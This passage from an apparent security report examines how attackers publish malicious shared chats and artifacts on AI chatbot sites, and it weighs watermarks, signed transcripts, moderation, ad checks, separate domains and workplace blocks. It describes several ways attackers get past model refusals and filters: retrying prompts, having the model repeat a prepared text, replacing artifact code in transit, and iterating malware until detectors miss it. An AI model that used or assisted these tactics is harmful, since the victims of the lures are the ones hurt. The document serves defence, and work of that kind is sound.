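*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary 200-token guide would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the guide has 140, *z* is about 5.7, and the chance of getting at least that many by luck is less than one in 100 million.

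Now suppose the attacker supplied the last 20 tokens, which contain a malicious command, and only half of them are green. The number of green tokens falls to about 136 and *z* to about 5.1, which is still very strong evidence of a watermark. The test would correctly identify the guide as the model's writing, even though the attacker supplied the harmful command.

A watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words. A given command can usually be written correctly in only one way, so the watermark can't steer the model toward green words. The same is true when a model copies a text it has been told to repeat. Google has used a more elaborate watermark in Gemini and tested it on nearly 20 million responses, according to Dathathri and colleagues (2024). OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but had not released it, partly because people could defeat it by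 having another model reword the text.

A signed transcript would be a record of the whole exchange, signed by the provider. The provider could hash the first message, then hash that result together with the second message, and so on, and sign the last hash. Removing or altering any message would change the last hash, so a checker would notice.

Signing would help most with copies posted elsewhere, such as a screenshot on Reddit or a chat pasted into a Medium article. On its own site, the provider has the original, so it could display a notice such as "The author left out four earlier messages" without any cryptography.

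### Four questions about one chat

The July lure, a chat titled "Running Claude Code on Mac", told readers to open Terminal and paste a command. It then listed what the installation would provide and assured them that it would not touch personal files. A reader deciding whether to trust the chat might ask four questions. The table shows how far each tool would help answer them if Anthropic had used it on that chat.

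| Tool | Did Claude write the text? | Did someone edit it? | Who published it? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's notice | Suggests it | No help | Gives a name the author chose | No help |
| Content credentials | Yes, if Anthropic signed the output | Reveals changes after signing | Identifies Anthropic, unless the record adds the author | No help |
| Watermark | Probably, for the prose | Mostly no help | No help | No help |
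| Signed transcript | Shows that Claude produced it, but not whether it was copying | Reveals cuts and changes | Identifies the account, if Anthropic includes it | No help |
| Verified author name | No help | No help | Yes, unless a thief is using the account | Only as far as the author deserves trust |

A signed transcript would confirm that Claude produced the words even if Claude was only repeating text the attacker gave it. The watermark might reveal such copying, since copied text should have a weaker pattern. This is an inference from how watermarks work, and nobody has published a test of it on a malicious chat.

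A shared chat could pass every check for tampering and still mislead readers, because attackers can shape Claude's answer before Claude gives it. They can try a request many times and share only the successful attempt, in a fresh chat. They can also influence the replies through standing instructions in their account settings, which are not part of the conversation. Anthropic leaves attachments out of shared chats, which protects honest users whose files may be private. But it also means that the reader of a malicious chat would not see a file that supplied the text.

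By default, credentials would do little to identify the publisher, because the company that made the tool signs them. A checker would show Anthropic's name, which the address bar already shows. The standard lets people and organizations add their own identity, but most people who share a chat would have no reason to, and a criminal would want to stay anonymous.

None of the tools can determine whether the command is safe, because that depends on what the attacker's server sends back, which can change from hour to hour while the chat stays the same. A better approach is to have a chatbot examine the command, as Kaspersky did with the fake Atlas guide. A provider could put a button for this beside every command on a shared page. The button should open a new chat, because continuing the attacker's conversation would keep the attacker's messages in the model's context.

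### When a true stamp helps the attacker

If Anthropic had added a badge reading "Verified: written by Claude" to the July lure, the badge might well have been accurate, but it would have made the lure more convincing. Readers want to know whether to run the command, and they could take "verified" to mean that it is safe, although the badge would confirm only where the text came from.

The FakeAgent attackers relied on the same confusion, because the genuine JetBrains signature on their program did not show that the library beside it had been altered.

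Research on how people react to content credentials is more encouraging, but it concerns a different kind of deception. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed social media posts with and without provenance information to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The information often led people to doubt deceptive images, especially when it showed that someone had combined several pictures. Incomplete or invalid information also led some people to disbelieve honest images.

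Those images were deceptive because of how they were made, so a record of the editing revealed the deception. The way the fake Claude guide was made is not deceptive, so if its credentials list Claude as the tool and no later edits, a reader who has learned to look for problems in credentials will find none.

Provenance would help more against fake chats, such as a ChatGPT conversation that a criminal invents and posts on their own site. A missing signature would suggest a forgery only if providers signed all their chats and readers' browsers checked the signatures. But criminals have little need to forge chats when they can publish genuine ones for free.

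A useful label would therefore tell readers who published the page rather than which model made it. A label such as "Published by a user. Anthropic has not checked this page." is better here than a verification badge because it is less impressive.

### Author names and anonymity

There is a strong case against putting the author's real name on every shared page, even though it could help show readers that a stranger was involved, which is the fact they most need to know. Nolan points out that people use chatbots to think out loud about work, health and legal problems, and reports that an earlier indexing episode exposed almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations on Google. Real names would have made every one of those exposures worse. Someone who shares a chat about a medical condition with a relative would also be naming themselves to anyone the relative forwards it to.

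Names would also give readers limited protection. Thompson and colleagues found that hiding a site's verified company name from Chrome users barely changed their behavior. A name that the provider doesn't check can do harm, as "Apple Support" did, and a weak check may be little better. In November 2022 Twitter began selling its blue check mark to subscribers, and somebody bought one for an account that posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Many readers still took the mark to mean that Twitter had confirmed who owned the account.

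OpenAI seems to have moved toward anonymity. It makes shared links anonymous by default but warns that some older sharing features may display the creator's name, and it still records an anonymity setting for each shared conversation.

DuckDuckGo goes furthest in keeping shared chats private. According to its *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai*, it encrypts them so that even the company can't read them, and the links expire after 30 days. But the encryption also prevents DuckDuckGo from scanning the chats for malicious commands, so it would depend on readers to report them, and 30 days is far longer than most of these campaigns need.

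ChatGPT and Claude withhold or replace the author's name on shared pages, but the companies know which account published each page and can ban that account. They could also show readers facts about the account that don't identify anyone, such as "This account is two days old" or "This account has published 40 pages this week". Criminals could get around these labels by using stolen accounts, but those cost more than new ones.

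Providers should restrict display names more than they do now. A provider could allow any name on pages shared with friends and colleagues, but refuse names that match well-known companies, including its own, on public pages. Organizations that want to use their name on public pages could prove their identity, and a badge would appear only after a real check. Apple could still publish a guide on claude.ai under its own name, while a guide from a criminal posing as Apple would be labeled "anonymous".

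Anthropic already has a better way to share artifacts meant for particular people, which is to invite them by email. The invitation shows the inviter's email address, and the recipient has to sign in with the address that received it. The recipient can therefore judge who sent the page, which the victim of a search ad can't do. Email invitations would also be of little use to the attackers described here, who don't know their victims' addresses in advance and need a page that any stranger can open.

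## Moderation, reporting and takedown

Labels leave a malicious page online, so they don't protect readers who overlook them. The provider can also block or remove the page, either when the chatbot writes the text, when the user publishes the page, when visitors start to arrive, or after someone reports it.

### When the chatbot writes the text

The earliest defense is for the model to refuse a harmful request. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), training teaches Claude to recognize harmful requests even when a user disguises them with framing or role-play. Separate models called classifiers monitor conversations in real time, each for a particular kind of violation. In Eye Security's experiment, Claude refused to build the fake human check, while ChatGPT ran code the team pasted in.

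Refusals depend on a request looking harmful, and many of these requests don't. A chatbot that refused to provide any command that downloads and runs a script would be of little use to programmers, who install genuine software such as Homebrew that way. Gemini's login screen is similar, because developers ask for login screens every day and the harm begins only when somebody publishes one under false pretenses.

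Refusing only commands with a disguised download address would affect few honest users. It would have covered the disk-space conversations, the Homebrew artifact and the claude.ai chats that Trend Micro examined, but attackers would soon switch to an innocent-looking address.

### When the user publishes the page

When a user publishes a page, the provider has the finished content and knows that the user wants other people to see it. OpenAI said in its transparency report for 2024 that it ran a specially trained version of its moderation model on shared conversations and GPTs. The model sorts text and images into categories of harm. OpenAI's examples were harassment, self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and violence. A malicious page written as polite Mac maintenance tips would not fit any of these categories.

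OpenAI could refuse to create a shared link, disable an existing one, or restrict a GPT to its builder. It also checked each GPT automatically when the builder first made it shareable, and again when the builder submitted it to the store. It used other classifiers to detect store entries that impersonated known brands. If OpenAI still had these checks in September 2026, the "Plus 5.6" assistant got past at least one of them. Its notice contained no obviously harmful words, and its builder may have added the link after the check.

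OpenAI's current description, *Transparency & content moderation*, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and human review, but does not specify which of them OpenAI applies to shared pages. Besides sorting text into categories, a reasoning model could check whether a guide is unsafe before OpenAI creates a link to it. ChatGPT recognized the fake Atlas guide as unsafe when Kaspersky asked about it.

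Anthropic checks conversations as they happen but, according to Huntress, does not vet artifacts beyond the standard notice. Both can be true because a classifier can monitor the chat where someone builds an artifact even if nobody reviews the published result.

After Trend Micro's report in June 2026, Anthropic was adding further safeguards to its shared chats, but Trend Micro does not say what they were. They did not prevent the July chat that carried the name "Apple Support", though Anthropic may not have finished adding them by then. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) said that the company had strengthened its safeguards after each operation it disrupted, which is too general to show what the shared-chat safeguards were or whether they were in place by July.

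Less is known about Google and xAI at this stage, though Gemini shows a click-through warning on shared Canvas apps. Grok lets authors revoke their own links, but this does not help when the author is the attacker.

A check at publication also lets attackers practice, because someone who is refused a link can reword the page and try again. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that automated this process for malware. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's programs and rebuilt the programs until they went undetected. The text of a lure is easier to vary than a program. A provider could make this harder by counting failed attempts against the account.

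### When visitors arrive

Trend Micro proposed that Anthropic look for shared conversations that are linked from paid ads and contain terminal commands, download instructions or ClickFix patterns. The ad condition is important because malicious pages are a tiny fraction of what users publish, so a search based on content alone could flag many harmless pages.

In this invented example, users publish 1,000,000 new pages, of which 100 are malicious. The provider has a detector that catches 95% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The provider could run it on every page, or only on the 2,000 pages that receive clicks from ads, 90 of which are malicious.

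| | All new pages | Pages with ad clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Pages checked | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious pages among them | 100 | 90 |
| Malicious pages flagged | 95 | about 86 |
| Harmless pages flagged | 9,999 | about 19 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 82% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Only the base rate, the share of checked pages that are malicious, has changed. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of malicious pages the detector catches and *w* the share of harmless pages it wrongly flags, then the share of correct flags is:

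*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

When *b* is one in 10,000, the 1% of harmless pages flagged by mistake far outnumber the malicious pages, so nearly all flags are wrong. When *b* is 4.5%, about four flags in five are right. At five minutes per flag, review takes about 840 hours with the first approach and less than nine with the second.

The narrower check misses the 10 malicious pages with no ad clicks, as well as the four or five that the detector fails to catch, so it finds about 86 of the 100 malicious pages instead of 95. A provider could find more of them by also checking pages that get sudden traffic from sources other than ads.

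The result depends on honest users rarely buying ads for their pages. That is probably true of chat transcripts, but it is less true of rendered pages, since a small business might advertise a web app it built in a chatbot. If 20,000 pages received ad clicks and 90 of them were malicious, only 30% of the flags would be correct. That might be manageable, but the provider would need a better detector before it removed pages automatically.

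Checks also need to be fast. The claude.ai chats in Trend Micro's records received about six hits each, so an overnight check would run after most victims had already visited. The provider would have to check a chat at the first ad click and perhaps show an interstitial page until the check finishes.

Google's ad tags in the URL would reveal many of these clicks, although an advertiser may be able to leave the tags out. Browsers also often report which site a visitor came from. Search engines shouldn't normally list shared chats, so a visit from Google is a reason to look more closely.

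The check would be weaker against a page that contains only a link, like the fake outage notice on chatgpt.com, because cloaking could hide the attacker's site from the detector. Trend Micro's proposal is still the most promising measure discussed here, because it uses the ads, which the criminals need to get visitors and can't easily give up. No provider has published a test of it.

### After a report

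Readers can report a ChatGPT shared conversation from the top of the page on the web, or from the three-dot menu on an iPhone, according to OpenAI's instructions. The option to report a GPT is in the menu under its name at the top left. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains that readers can report a shared conversation without signing in, which is useful because people who arrive from an ad may have no account.

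Victims who don't realize they have been tricked won't use these buttons, and in the documented cases most reports that led to removal came from security companies. Little has been published about how fast providers then acted.

| Page | What is known about its removal |
|---|---|
| Disk-space conversation on ChatGPT, December 2025 | Link still up at least half a day after Huntress published its findings |
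| Homebrew artifact on Claude, February 2026 | Removed 16 hours after AdGuard reported it |
| Shared Claude chats, May–June 2026 | Disabled after Trend Micro's report, on an unknown date |
| Fake Claude download page, July 2026 | Removed by July 22, within two days of Huntress noticing the infections |
| First "Plus 5.6" GPT, September 2026 | Removed by September 25, after Huntress reported it |
| Second GPT in the same campaign | Found September 27; still online when a reporter checked for an article published September 29 |

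Only the February case has a known start and end. Huntress writes that such campaigns may last "only hours or days" before the provider removes the content, which roughly matches the table's figures for single pages.

Campaigns last longer than individual chats. *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026), published on May 12 by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, described the ads leading to shared Claude chats. Trend Micro was still recording visits to such chats a month later, so removing them one at a time was evidently not enough.

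A provider could use each abuse report to find related pages by searching its other published pages for the same server address, wording or account. OpenAI's 2024 report says its investigators search for activity that could be used to defraud people, and that they act on the associated accounts. Attackers can change the server address as easily as the page, but each change takes some work.

### What the companies count

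Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* says the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. It does not break the bans down by reason, and they include accounts that broke Anthropic's rules on supported countries, so the increase does not show whether malicious shared pages became more common. Neither set of figures counts removed chats or artifacts.

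Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals were about 11% of the appeals but less than 0.4% of the bans. The true rate of mistaken bans is probably between the two, since some wrongly banned users don't appeal and some users who appeal were rightly banned.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows counts of government requests and child-safety reports, but none for shared links. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains the more detailed spreadsheets the company publishes under EU law. These sort moderation by type of violation, detection method and type of restriction, so a malicious shared conversation would be hard to pick out.

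The spreadsheets also include median response times, but the medians for broad categories can be misleading. OpenAI calculates them from the medians of their subcategories, without weighting by the number of reports. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports with a median of one hour and another had two reports with a median of 99 hours, the broad category would show a median of 50 hours, even though about half of the reports took an hour or less.

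Counts of actions can also mislead, because OpenAI records warnings to users under suspensions and counts two actions when it removes a page and closes the author's account.

To judge a provider's takedowns, an outsider would need to know how many malicious shared pages it removed, how long each stayed online, and how many visitors each had. Providers hold all of this in their own records.

### Who should stop the pages

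When Eye Security reported that a ChatGPT canvas could contain a ClickFix lure, OpenAI replied that phishing was outside its bug bounty program. Tas thinks the platform is responsible. He argues that link sharing and code execution need careful design to prevent misuse, and that this applies to any service that lets the public share web pages without clear warnings.

A researcher who gets an "out of scope" reply may not know who at the company, if anyone, will act on the report. A provider could pass such reports to its abuse team and tell the researcher so.

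Ad companies share the responsibility because they take money to put the page in front of people. Google's *Abusing the ad network* bans malware in any software that an advertised site hosts or links to. Advertising a shared conversation that contains a command to download malware plainly breaks the spirit of that rule. Google says it suspends the advertiser's account on detection, without warning and normally permanently. If an ad breaks its rules on where ads may lead, Google warns the advertiser at least seven days before any suspension. An attacker whose ad Google rejects only for its address can therefore keep the account for a while and try again.

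In 2025 Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads and caught over 99% of rule-breaking ads before anyone saw them, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026). If the percentage applies to that total, up to 83 million rule-breaking ads still ran. That count can't include ads that Google never identified as breaking its rules.

Trend Micro wants Google to demand stronger verification from advertisers who link to shared conversations, but verification alone has limits. 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers* describes a malicious ad whose Bulgarian advertiser had passed Google's identity check, which requires legal documents. After somebody reported the ad, Google removed it and suspended the account.

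Comparing the verified advertiser with the domain's owner might help more. An ad that leads to claude.ai but comes from a company with no connection to Anthropic deserves human review, though Google would need a way to recognize advertising agencies that work for Anthropic.

Google is moving partly in this direction. Under its *Updates to Limited ad serving Policy (June 2026)* (2026), Google may show an ad less often on certain searches if it refers to another brand and leaves people unsure who the advertiser is. Google will not finish introducing the change until 2028. An ad for Claude that leads to the real claude.ai might also pass an automated check for this kind of confusion, even when the advertiser has no connection to Anthropic.

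The fake Claude download page got its visitors from Bing. Microsoft's *Relevance and quality policies* listed malware and phishing sites among the sites the company might exclude completely. That rule fits a site the attacker owns, but Microsoft would be unlikely to exclude all of claude.ai because of one artifact.

### Duties under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers hosting services, which store information at a user's request. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it has to act "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access. Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content, and a sufficiently precise report can count as knowledge. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* points to a form for these reports. The law doesn't define "expeditiously" in hours, so it is hard to say whether 16 hours would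 be fast enough.

Article 8 of the DSA prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users store, so the DSA doesn't require providers to scan every shared page, though they may choose to.

Article 6 of the DSA protects providers from liability for information that a user provided, but the provider's own model writes part of a shared conversation. If ChatGPT composed the malicious guide, OpenAI may find it harder to argue that it only stored the text. If the attacker had ChatGPT repeat a prepared text, the case looks more like ordinary hosting. Investigators have not settled which happened in the known attacks. Anthropic says that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the DSA, but does not list them in its overview.

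On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the general duties already applied to ChatGPT, although The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gave the removal of illegal content as an example of the tougher rules. OpenAI also has to assess the systemic risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content, by the end of December. It must then take effective measures against the risks it finds, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

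It is unclear whether this assessment has to cover shared conversations, because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess. The same reasoning might extend to pages shared from a chat. They also note that researchers will gain a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. If that includes shared conversations, researchers could make the first independent count of malicious ones.

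Anthropic put Claude's EU user numbers well below the 45 million threshold for the six months to October 2025. Unless they have since risen past it, Anthropic has only the general duties for Claude, not the stricter ones. The Commission opened an investigation into xAI's Grok and the recommender systems of the social network X in January 2026.

Enforcement is too slow to affect an individual campaign. The Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026, two years after designating it. The law's main effect will probably be on what providers build and record in advance.

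### Privacy objections to scanning

A person who shares a link to a chat about an illness with a relative hasn't published it in any ordinary sense, even though anyone with the link can open it. They may reasonably object to the provider searching it for signs of crime.

An automated check for malicious commands, though, would add little intrusion, because the companies' software already processes most of the same data. OpenAI says it uses automated tools and human review to monitor activity on its services, and Anthropic's classifiers already examine conversations that nobody has shared.

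Human review is the bigger intrusion on privacy. In the invented example, staff who looked at every flag would read 9,999 harmless pages if the provider checked everything, and about 19 if it checked only pages with ad clicks. The narrower check is therefore also more private, and it would almost never include a chat sent to a relative, because nobody buys ads for such a chat.

A scanner built to find malware could also be used later to search for something else, or authorities could seek its records. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. A provider could reduce these risks by examining only commands and outgoing links, and by keeping no record of pages that pass. It would then miss some lures that rely on ordinary prose, such as a false outage notice with a link to a respectable site.

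Moderation mistakes would do the most harm to people who share dangerous commands for good reasons, such as security teachers and analysts showing colleagues an attack. A warning screen with a quick appeal would harm them less than a ban. The provider could reserve immediate removal for pages that contain a malicious command and receive ad traffic, since these are much less likely to have an innocent explanation.

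## Separate domains, sharing limits and workplace controls

Moderation works only if a person or a program recognizes the malicious page. Providers can also restrict what every published page can do, where it appears and who can open it, without judging its content. Employers can add their own restrictions on staff computers.

### How Claude isolates a page's code

Under browsers' same-origin rule, code from one origin can't read pages or stored data from another. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as `https`), a host name and a port (a number that identifies a service on a server). The path isn't part of the origin, so `claude.ai/share/abc` and Claude's settings page have the same origin. If Anthropic ran users' code directly on claude.ai, a malicious page might be able to read a signed-in visitor's chats.

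Anthropic avoids this by running the code on a separate domain. An artifact's page on claude.ai contains a frame, which displays a second page inside the first. The security company Pluto Security found that the frame loads from an address ending in `frame.claudeusercontent.com`, and that every artifact has its own host name there. An artifact's code therefore can't read anything on claude.ai or in another artifact.

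The outer page also sandboxes the frame, so the browser restricts what the page inside can do. For example, Anthropic blocks any download that an artifact starts by itself. Willison's *How Anthropic built Artifacts* quotes the developers as saying they also rely on "full-site process isolation". The browser runs different sites as separate processes, so a flaw that one site exploits is less likely to expose another.

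The third layer is a content security policy, a list of rules that the server sends with a page and the browser enforces. Claude's policy lets an artifact run any script it contains, but the script can connect only to the artifact's own address, and forms can't submit data anywhere else. Pluto Security built an artifact that tried to contact an outside server in five ways, and the browser blocked all five. A fake login form in an artifact could still collect a password, but couldn't send it to an outside server. In the ChatGPT canvas that Eye Security tested, such a form could have sent the password out if the visitor clicked Allow.

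This layer may have a gap. According to Anthropic's documentation, artifacts made in Claude Code can load JavaScript libraries from five outside hosts. Two of these, `cdn.jsdelivr.net` and `unpkg.com`, deliver any package on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code that anyone can publish to. An attacker could in principle keep part of a page's code there, where a scan of the artifact alone would miss it. The policy that Pluto Security captured doesn't include those hosts, so Anthropic may have changed the rule.

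### What the isolation leaves open

These measures protect the reader's account from the page's code, but they don't change what the reader sees or believes. The address bar shows the outer page's claude.ai address, not the `claudeusercontent.com` domain the content comes from.

The fake download page in the FakeAgent campaign presumably ran inside such a frame, but it still worked. It only had to look like Anthropic's page and include a link in the form of a button, because the policy restricts what a page loads in the background and doesn't control where a click takes the reader.

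Anthropic's server also does not check what a page contains, according to Pluto Security. The rules against impersonation and fake login forms are in the instructions that Claude reads when it builds an artifact. Pluto Security replaced a page's code on its way to Anthropic, and the server published the replacement. The refusal that Tas praised therefore offers less protection, because a determined person could publish a page that Claude never wrote.

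The viewer's connected apps are better protected. An artifact can display live data from services such as a calendar, but only through the viewer's own connections and with the viewer's permission. These features don't run for people outside the author's organization, so a stranger's artifact can't reach a victim's email this way.

### Moving user pages to a different domain

A provider could also show users' pages on a separate domain, visible in the address bar, as OpenAI does with `chatgpt.site` and xAI with `grok.me`. Shared conversations and Claude artifacts could move to such domains too.

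Moving user pages to a separate domain would help filtering most. Even without decrypting traffic, an employer could block or warn about those pages while still allowing the chatbot, and security companies could score the two domains separately. Ads for shared conversations could also no longer display `chatgpt.com`.

A separate domain would help readers less unless its name were plainly different from the provider's. Many people judge an address by any familiar name in it, so they would probably take `chatgpt.site` for OpenAI's own site, and a fake outage notice there would look almost as plausible as on `chatgpt.com`. `claudeusercontent.com` is more informative, but it still begins with "claude".

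A domain name without the brand would be safest. It would also match OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Sites, which few visitors will read. The terms state that hosting a Site does not mean OpenAI reviews, endorses or approves it.

Moving shared chats to a separate domain would inconvenience honest users. A colleague who receives a link to an unfamiliar domain may hesitate to open it, and office filters that block new domains might block the link. Someone who wanted to continue a shared ChatGPT conversation would have to go to the main domain to sign in. Providers would also lose some free advertising, which may be one reason they haven't made this change.

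Separate domains also protect the provider. Until September 2025, the web host statichost.eu hosted customers' sites on subdomains of its own domain. According to *Google Safe Browsing incident* (Selin, 2025), a wave of phishing sites arrived over a weekend, and Google flagged the entire domain for about six hours. Visitors to honest customers' sites and to the company's own site saw a warning or couldn't get through. Selin deleted the phishing sites, asked Google for a review, and now gives new sites a `statichost.page` address.

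The move keeps Google's next warning off the company's own site, but honest customers on `statichost.page` still share a domain with any phishers who sign up. A separate domain for AI pages would have the same problem. Google is very unlikely to flag all of chatgpt.com, but it might flag `chatgpt.site`. That risk would give OpenAI a strong reason to remove malicious pages quickly, and honest Site owners would suffer if it didn't.

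Attackers can also abuse a new domain once it becomes trusted. As people publish useful pages on it, employers and filter makers have reason to allow it, as many did with `github.io`. In the campaign Trend Micro reported, the attackers used GitLab's separate domain for four weeks before moving to claude.ai.

A separate subdomain protects readers less than a separate domain. *Possible ACR Stealer From Page Impersonating Claude* (Duncan, 2026) reported that its author could reliably find fake Claude pages through Google ads in May 2026, often at `sites.google.com`. A filter can block that host name, but readers still see `google.com` in the address.

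Separate domains would probably reduce these attacks but not end them, because most of the fake AI sites and software in Sophos's cases did not need the provider's domain.

### The Public Suffix List

If each user page has its own subdomain, browsers must treat the subdomains as belonging to different people. Otherwise, a site can normally set a cookie for its whole registered domain. On a hypothetical host, a script at `anna.userpages.example` could interfere with Ben's site by setting a cookie that the browser would also send to `ben.userpages.example`.

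The Public Suffix List prevents this. It is a volunteer-maintained text file of endings under which different parties can register names. Endings such as `com` and `co.uk` have to be listed because no formula can work out that `co.uk` functions like `com` while most two-part names don't. The list also has a private section for companies that give subdomains to customers who don't trust each other, with entries such as `github.io`.

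According to Mozilla's *Public Suffix List/Uses*, the registered domain is the public suffix plus one more label. If `userpages.example` is not on the list, it is the registered domain for all its users' pages. If it is on the list, `anna.userpages.example` becomes a registered domain of its own, and the browser blocks it from setting cookies for other users' pages.

Some firewalls also consult the list when an administrator writes a wildcard rule. They accept `*.github.com` but reject `*.github.io` as too broad, which prevents the administrator from accidentally trusting every GitHub user's site. Selin has applied to add `statichost.page` to the list, hoping to limit the damage from another incident, though this depends on whether each blocklist takes the list into account.

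The Public Suffix List's maintainers say that a listing is not "any indication of security or trust". Only a domain's owner can request an entry in the private section. M3AAWG (2023), an industry group that works against online abuse, reported that one or two volunteers maintained the list, which then had 9,087 entries. Many programs contain an old copy of the list, so they may not recognize a new entry for some time.

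Readers never see the list, and it can't separate pages that differ only by path. OpenAI couldn't list `chatgpt.com/share/`, for example. To use the list, it would have to give each conversation its own subdomain.

### Limits on who can share

Business accounts have the tightest sharing limits, notably ChatGPT workspaces and Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. On those Claude plans, an administrator can still let staff invite outsiders to a chat by email, and an owner can allow public links to artifacts but not to chats. Anthropic says the setting for public artifact links is off by default, but Pluto Security found it on in its own organization's account, so administrators should check it. Turning it off also disables existing public links.

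These rules mainly prevent employees from publishing something confidential. They do little against criminals, who can open personal accounts.

The table shows how several limits would apply to seven cases: the disk-space chats, the fake Atlas guide, the "Apple Support" chats, the Homebrew artifact, the fake outage page, the FakeAgent artifact and the "Plus 5.6" GPT.

| Limit | Existing example | Effect on the seven cases |
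|---|---|---|
| Links open only within the author's organization | ChatGPT workspaces | None, if the attackers used personal accounts |
| No public links for anyone | No provider covered here | Would have stopped all seven |
| Links expire after 30 days | Shared chats on Duck.ai | Probably none |
| At most 100 visitors per page | None; Claude limits email invitations to 50 outsiders per artifact | Would have cut off most visits to the two artifacts |
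| Only paying users can publish | ChatGPT Sites, newer Claude artifacts | Would have added a small cost |
| Readers must sign in | Custom GPTs | Didn't stop "Plus 5.6" |
| No links to other sites | None known for all links | Would have stopped the outage page, FakeAgent and "Plus 5.6" in their known form |

**Expiry dates** don't take effect soon enough to stop these attacks. Even Duck.ai's 30-day limit is too long, and OpenAI doesn't let users set an expiry date for shared links. A one-day limit might have helped, but it would annoy people who open a colleague's link after the weekend. Expiry is more useful for privacy, because it removes old chats that their authors have forgotten.

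**A visitor limit** would work better against these attacks. With a limit of 100, the Homebrew artifact would have lost more than 99% of its roughly 21,000 views, and the FakeAgent artifact more than 98% of its 7,100. The attackers could have published more pages, but matching the Homebrew total would have taken about 210, each with its own address to advertise. This is possible, since the campaign Trend Micro reported used more than 100 shared chats, so the provider would also have to limit how many public pages a new account can create. Pages that reached the visitor limit could go to a reviewer instead of closing, so that popular honest pages could stay open.

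The limit would have done much less against the shared Claude chats. In Trend Micro's partial records, the busiest one had 55 hits.

**Paid accounts** cost little compared with a search ad campaign. Payment leaves a record that can help investigators, but a criminal can use a stolen card or a stolen account. Infostealers make account theft easy because the cookies they copy can include a victim's ChatGPT or Claude session. Identity checks would be a bigger obstacle, although a malicious advertiser has passed Google's. Such checks would also be hard to justify for someone who wants to share a recipe.

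**Blocking outgoing links** would have broken three of the attacks, but the other four had the attacker's address inside a command and needed no link. Anthropic already does not allow public links to artifacts that connect to other websites. This restriction seems to cover pages that exchange data with another site, but it is unclear whether it covers ordinary links.

A general ban on links would hurt honest authors, because chatbots use them to cite sources. A provider could instead show a screen naming the destination before the reader leaves. To be useful against addresses like FakeAgent's, which began with `claude.ai`, the screen should display only the registered domain, which the provider's software could identify using the Public Suffix List.

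### Blocking pages at work

An employer whose gateway decrypts traffic, or whose filter runs in the browser, can block users' pages by path. The published addresses begin in several ways:

- **ChatGPT:** `/share/`, `/s/`, `/canvas/shared/` and `/g/`
- **Claude:** `/share/`, `/public/artifacts/` and `/code/artifact/`
- **Gemini:** `/share/` and `/gem/`

A rule that covers only `/share/` would have missed the fake outage notice, whose address began with `chatgpt.com/s/`, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Providers can add new paths at any time, so somebody has to keep the rules up to date. A warning may be better than a block, because staff receive legitimate shared links from customers and colleagues.

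Employers that don't decrypt web traffic have one option for Claude, which is to block `claudeusercontent.com`. Anthropic tells companies with restricted networks to allow this domain because artifacts load from it, so blocking it should disable artifacts while Claude itself continues to work. This would probably have kept the FakeAgent page from appearing, but it would also block colleagues' artifacts and would not block shared chats.

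A ChatGPT workspace's settings also determine whether members can open conversation links shared from personal accounts. Restricting these links could protect staff who are signed in to their work account, but probably not those who open one in another browser.

Browser tools like Push Security's can check a page's content and behavior, so they don't depend on its address. But a tool that can read every page an employee opens is also a valuable target for criminals, as the takeover of Cyberhaven's browser extension showed.

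Ad blocking is cheap and would have covered more of the reported attacks than any other workplace measure discussed here. In all seven cases, at least some of the victims or readers came through a search ad. Huntress recommends ad blockers for individuals, and a company can install one on every work browser. Ad blockers would not stop links in emails and chat messages, or malicious pages that reach the top of ordinary search results, as the fake DeepSeek repository did on Bing.

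### Do computers warn about pasted commands?

Apple added a Terminal paste warning in macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). The alert reads "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and lists chat agents among the places where scammers put instructions to paste commands into Terminal.

According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, macOS shows an alert when a user who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a command copied from somewhere such as a website or chat agent. The user can still choose "Paste Anyway". macOS shows a separate alert when it recognizes known malware in a command or script, which it then blocks.

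The first alert follows much of the advice from research on warnings. It interrupts people at the moment of danger, and most people will rarely see it, so they are less likely to get used to it. It suits someone who found a disk-cleaning command in a shared chat. Apple gives no figure for how many people paste anyway.

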